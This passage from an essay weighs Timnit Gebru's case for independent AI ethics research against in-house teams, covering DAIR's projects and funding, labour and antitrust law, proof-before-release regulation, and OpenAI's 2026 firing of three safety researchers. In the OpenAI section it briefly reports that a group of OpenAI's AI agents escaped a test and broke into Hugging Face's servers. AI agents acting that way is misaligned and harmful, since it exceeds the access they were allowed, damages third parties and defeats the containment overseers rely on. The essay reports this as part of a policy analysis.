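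Bing Image Creator, which appears in the same document, now offers MAI-Image-2, a model Microsoft built itself. The developers identified explicit violence, nudity and dangers to children as the main risks of this model and its predecessor. They ran several rounds of tests and tightened the filters on images of children, accepting that this would block some harmless ones. Their main risks do not include the imitation of living artists, which the Ethics and Society team had warned about in 2022.

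### OpenAI's dismissals, October 2026

In March 2023, while other companies were cutting, an OpenAI spokesperson told the Post that it was expanding its teams for policy research, safety and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). In October 2026, at least a week after news of the dismissals came out, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

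The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Korbak said he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face.

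The story does not mention Gebru, and she did not make the comparison with her own case. In both disputes, the company objected to the researchers' conduct, while the researchers believed their work was the real cause. Both also involved the company's control over what its researchers may tell outsiders, the starting point of her argument. But the three researchers OpenAI fired studied the safety of advanced AI rather than its social harms, and OpenAI dismissed individuals without closing a team. METR had already published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, so if OpenAI meant to prevent outside scrutiny of it, the firings came too late. OpenAI did not specify which information it says the three mishandled, so nobody outside the company can check either account.

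## What does she want instead, and would independence solve the problem?

Gebru set out her programme in an essay for the Guardian in December 2021, a few days after she launched DAIR. She wrote that when people asked which rules would protect the public from dangerous uses of AI, as they often did, she always began with labour protections and antitrust measures. This disappointed some who had expected rules about the technology itself. She wanted those rules too, but thought it mattered more to curb the companies' power and strengthen the people who speak up about harm. She also called for government money for research institutes outside both the large technology companies and the elite universities tied to them.

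### Labour law, antitrust and public money

Labour protections address the weakness Gebru knew best, that an employer can dismiss its critic. Brown reports that at EmTech MIT that year, she asked for whistleblower protection for AI researchers, anti-discrimination laws, and labour laws strong enough to let researchers organise against projects they think are going wrong. She included anti-discrimination laws because people from marginalised groups are often the first to see how a system could hurt people like them, so a company that drives them out also loses their warnings.

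Some of this law now exists, but it would rarely help an in-house ethics team. TIME's *Why Timnit Gebru Isn’t Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI's Problems* (2022) explains that California's Silenced No More Act stops big companies from using non-disclosure agreements to silence employees who complain of harassment or discrimination. The act would not have helped Gebru publish a paper on language models. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, protects certain employees of the largest AI developers who report a danger of catastrophe, but racial bias in a product would hardly qualify.

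Gebru says less about how antitrust would help. Presumably a researcher who falls out with one company would have more places to go if a handful of firms did not dominate the field, and smaller companies would have less influence over governments. But breaking up the leaders could worsen the race she complains about by producing more competitors, each with even less time for ethics work. Antitrust would therefore need to come with rules that slow every company down equally.

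Gebru proposes public funding as an answer to corporate control of the research agenda. At EmTech MIT, she said an independent institute can study things that will not make a company money now, or show fundamental flaws in a technology the company already uses. She did not think universities were a safe alternative because, in her experience, they had their own problems with gatekeeping and harassment, and their incentives did not reward long-term research. She also cited *The Grey Hoodie Project*, by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, which compares technology companies' funding of academic AI research with the tobacco industry's funding of research on smoking.

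### Proof before release

Gebru also wants companies to prove their products are not harmful before releasing them. She told the Ford Foundation that even under the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, the burden of proof often falls on the people harmed. She added that regulators only have to know what an AI system's effects are, not how it works. She asked in Communications of the ACM's *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI* why technology should be exempt when makers of food, toys, cars and medicine have to warn people about potential harms.

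Of Gebru's proposals, requiring companies to show a regulator evidence of safety before a launch would probably help in-house teams most. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team could only try to persuade its colleagues. Under such a rule, the company would need people to produce the evidence, and cutting them would delay the product.

Her comparison is loose, however, because a warning label is much less than proof of harmlessness, which no regulator demands even of medicines. Drug companies have to show that a drug's benefits outweigh its harms for a particular use. That standard would suit the AI that Gebru prefers, which does one defined task, but it would be hard to apply to a chatbot. In *Frugal AI* (2026), an interview published by the AI Now Institute, which researches the power of technology companies, she said that systems like ChatGPT are "never going to be safe" because nobody has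 defined their task. Her example was Whisper, an OpenAI speech-recognition model that doctors use to transcribe notes. It reportedly turned a remark about a necklace into a story about a man with a "terror knife".

A strict rule might therefore keep general-purpose chatbots off the market. Many people would see that as a reason to reject the rule, since they find chatbots useful. Gebru asked in the same interview, "Why do we need chatbots?"

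While the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, she called its exception for general-purpose models "quite worrisome". The final law, passed in 2024, imposes duties on the developers of those models but does not require them to prove that the models are harmless.

### The Distributed AI Research Institute

DAIR is Gebru's attempt to do research on these terms without waiting for new laws. She launched it on 2 December 2021, exactly a year after Google ended her employment. TIME reported that it had $3.7 million from philanthropies including the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations. Code for Science & Society, the nonprofit that took DAIR on as a project, also named the Kapor Center among the first funders.

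When Gebru thought of starting an institute, the first word that came to her was "distributed". She told the Ford Foundation that she wanted people around the world to influence AI without having to leave their communities. One such person is Meron Estefanos, a journalist and activist who has spent 17 years negotiating the release of kidnapped refugees. Academic researchers often rely on people with this kind of knowledge but keep the credit. Stanford HAI reported that Gebru wanted Estefanos to be a research fellow with proper pay and "her name on the work".

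DAIR's list of staff and fellows includes computer scientists, sociologists, a former Amazon delivery driver who became a labour organiser, and the lead organiser of Turkopticon, which campaigns for people doing piecework on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. At least four people on the list, including Gebru and Hanna, used to work at Google.

In the Data Workers' Inquiry, a recent project, people who label data and moderate content for AI companies study their own working conditions. Since 2024, 35 workers from 13 countries have taken part, according to Digital Constitutionalism Network's *Data Workers’ Inquiry receives Award of Distinction at Prix Ars Electronica 2026* (2026). Milagros Miceli, who leads research at DAIR, had earlier studied data labellers in Bulgaria. The labellers were Syrian refugees who worked from English instructions, though most spoke Levantine Arabic.

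DAIR still relies on some of its original funders. Ford Foundation's *General Support* records a grant of $1.25 million for January 2025 to September 2026, and MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* records $800,000 for 22 months, awarded in 2025. Together the grants provide about $2 million over a little under two years, though DAIR may have other income. Both are for general support, so DAIR chooses its own research. They are also short, and the Ford grant has already ended.

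### Mapping apartheid's legacy from satellite images

Apartheid governments in South Africa forced Black people to live in townships, apart from white suburbs. The law changed in the early 1990s, but the settlement pattern is still visible from the air. Raesetje Sefala, who grew up in a township and became DAIR's first research fellow, led a project to measure this pattern. Gebru said the aim was to give people in townships firm evidence that their quality of life was worse than that of people in the suburbs.

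*Constructing a visual dataset to study the effects of spatial apartheid* (Sefala, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes the first public dataset for this purpose. The team collected 6,768 high-resolution satellite images from South Africa's nine provinces and labelled 550 of them, using land-use boundaries and the coordinates of buildings. The labels divide the land into wealthy areas, non-wealthy areas, non-residential neighbourhoods and vacant land. Researchers can train a computer-vision model on labelled images like these to classify the land in other images, then compare images from different years to see where each kind of neighbourhood has grown.

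DAIR put the results on a public map, where anyone can report a neighbourhood they think is mislabelled. The researchers also wrote a datasheet, a document that explains a dataset's purpose and limitations. Gebru had proposed that all machine learning developers write them. In remarks to Al Jazeera that DAIR reproduces, Sefala later said that townships were still expanding and that their plots seemed as small as under apartheid.

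Gebru told Communications of the ACM that work like this is very hard to publish in computer science. The paper's main innovation was a method for building a dataset, while the field tends to reward new algorithms. The paper did appear in a datasets track at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

The project is a good example of research that starts from a community's needs, but it is a poor test of whether outsiders can replace in-house ethics teams. It does not examine any technology company's product, so no company had a reason to obstruct it. Most of the work must also predate DAIR, since the paper came out in the month of the launch. The Data Workers' Inquiry is a better test, because it examines something AI companies would rather not publicise. But neither project examines a product before its release, as Microsoft's team did.

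### Her position in 2026

Gebru's main demand has not changed. When Scientific American asked what American science needed, she said that its incentives must be separate from corporations and the military, and that "the funding needs to come from a different place". She did not say where, though in 2021 she had named governments.

She now talks more about small organisations that build their own technology. Her favourite example is Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand company that makes tools to revive the Māori language. It refused to license its data to an American company because, it said, everything it does has to serve Māori people first. It also built its own computing cluster, a sort of small data centre, and DAIR is copying the idea. DAIR calculates that a single investment of $400,000 would buy computing power that costs almost $2 million a year to rent from a cloud provider. On those figures,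 the cluster would pay for itself in less than three months. That presumably assumes constant use, and she did not mention the cost of electricity or maintenance. The saving could still be large, and DAIR would not have to rent computers from Amazon or Google while criticising them.

In *Frugal AI*, Gebru proposed that small language companies form a federation. They would share data and offer customers a single interface, so that someone who needed both Ghanaian and Ethiopian languages would not need several suppliers. She said that when Meta announced a model that could translate 200 languages, investors told some of these companies to close. General-purpose models have improved greatly, so it is hard to argue that they are poor tools for everyone. Her case is stronger for languages with little text online, where local knowledge and carefully chosen data matter more.

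Gebru remains as hostile to self-regulation as she was when she spoke to the Guardian in 2023. In late September 2026, leading AI executives signed voluntary safety standards with President Trump. Two days later, in an interview that Goodman (2026) published as *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, she accused the industry's leaders of lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws.

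### What outsiders can see

Outside researchers usually cannot test a system before its release or examine a company's internal data. Microsoft's team could warn about Bing Image Creator before launch, and Twitter's could measure political bias on the site, because they worked inside the companies. Users noticed the bias in Twitter's photo cropping only after it had affected them.

Gebru's own research offers a partial answer. For the paper *Gender Shades*, she and Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab tested facial-recognition systems already on the market. According to TIME, systems from IBM and Microsoft were almost perfect on white people but not on people with darker skin, particularly Black women, and the research forced both companies to update their data sets. The researchers did not need access to the companies' code, but the study was not entirely the work of outsiders, because Gebru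 was working at Microsoft at the time.

Testing a released product can still be risky. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues warned that AI companies' terms of service discourage safety research, because researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. They asked the companies to promise not to punish people who test their systems in good faith. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues borrowed more ideas from software security, proposing a standard form for reporting flaws, programmes at each developer to receive the reports, and a shared system for passing them on, since a flaw in one company's model often affects other companies' models.

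These measures would make outside testing safer and more useful, but they would not give outsiders access to unreleased systems. The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further on internal data by letting approved researchers request it from the largest online platforms to study risks to society, so in principle an outsider could now attempt a study like Twitter's.

For unreleased products, outsiders depend on an invitation from the company or on help from its staff. Gebru recommends the latter. She told the Ford Foundation that people inside companies often know what is happening "before the rest of us do", and advised them to form partnerships with outsiders and "funnel information" to them. Following this advice is risky without the whistleblower protection she also wants. Whichever side is right about the details, OpenAI's dismissal of its three safety researchers shows that staff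 can lose their jobs over such contacts.

### Who can delay a launch

DAIR says on its website that it aims to "block" AI that does more harm than good, but it has no authority over anyone's product and can only publish, campaign and advise. Most in-house teams could not stop a launch either, though they could ask for changes while those were still easy to make.

Gebru wants regulators and organised workers to have the power instead. Workers have used it at least once, when Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract for AI that could improve drone strikes and the company did not renew it. No in-house ethics team is known to have won as big a concession. But several people involved in activism after those protests told TIME that Google had later fired them or forced them out. Collective action can also fail. Almost 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 other people signed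 a letter supporting Gebru, according to Brown, but she did not get her job back.

Publishing criticism after a launch works more slowly. Gebru told Communications of the ACM that by the time laws catch up with companies, "they have already moved on to the next thing". Critics spend their time proving harm instead of building something better. Her answer to the problem of authority therefore depends mostly on a law requiring proof before release. Such a law looks unlikely in the United States, where the latest federal standards are voluntary. Without one, independent research can embarrass a company into fixing a product but can rarely stop a launch.

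### Who pays for independent research

Gebru raised this objection herself in the Guardian essay. While setting up DAIR, she noticed that the technology leaders who push out people like her also control much of big philanthropy and influence the government's plans for AI research. If she offended a potential funder, she and her colleagues could lose their jobs. Labour law gives employees some protection, however weak, but grant applicants have no similar protection.

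When Communications of the ACM asked about this, she said that most of DAIR's grants were unrestricted but that she did not know how long they would last. She wanted enough sources of income, including some earned by DAIR itself, that losing one would not be "a big deal". DAIR does not yet have that range of income, and according to its website, it is still working out whether there are services it can provide.

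A funder has less control than an employer. Google could order Gebru to withdraw a paper, while a foundation that dislikes a paper can usually only refuse the next grant. If DAIR has several funders, one refusal may not close it. Most of its early money came from foundations whose wealth has nothing to do with AI. The remaining danger is self-censorship, which is hard to detect from outside. In the Ford Foundation interview, one of DAIR's main funders was asking the questions, which is a small example of how close these relationships can be.

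Other independent organisations have raised far more, often from sources closer to the industry. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists $22.7 million in October 2026 alone from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy whose main donors include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists the 2025 backers of FAR.AI, which researches the safety of advanced AI. They included a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. These examples suggest that groups which insist on distance from the industry may have to stay small, though they don't show that anyone influenced the research.

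Pooled funds could help because a group is less vulnerable if it displeases one donor, although it then depends on whoever runs the pool. The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025* describes 17 funding partners who together supported 60 organisations, more than half of them working on social and environmental justice.

Government money, Gebru's preferred solution, could pay for much more. The United States is piloting a National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data. But it does not fund the kind of institutes she wants, and technology companies supply some of its resources. Governments also have a stake in AI, which they buy for their armies and police, so an institute that criticised government surveillance could end up in the position Gebru was in at Google. A new administration can also cancel what the last one funded. Long grants,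 awarded by a body that ministers cannot direct, would reduce these risks, but Gebru has not published a detailed design for such a body.

### Rivals or complements?

Research inside companies and research outside them mostly complement each other. Insiders see products early and have the data, while outsiders can publish without an employer's permission and keep working after a company loses interest. People also move between the two, as DAIR's former Google employees have. Gebru still directs some of her advice to employees of the large companies.

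In-house ethics work conflicts with outside oversight when a company uses it as an argument against that oversight. Gebru warned the Ford Foundation's audience about a similar tactic in corporate philanthropy, where a company can point to the good causes it supports and ask regulators to leave it alone. Members of an in-house ethics team could make their work harder to use this way by supporting the outside checks Gebru wants, which would also give their own warnings more force.
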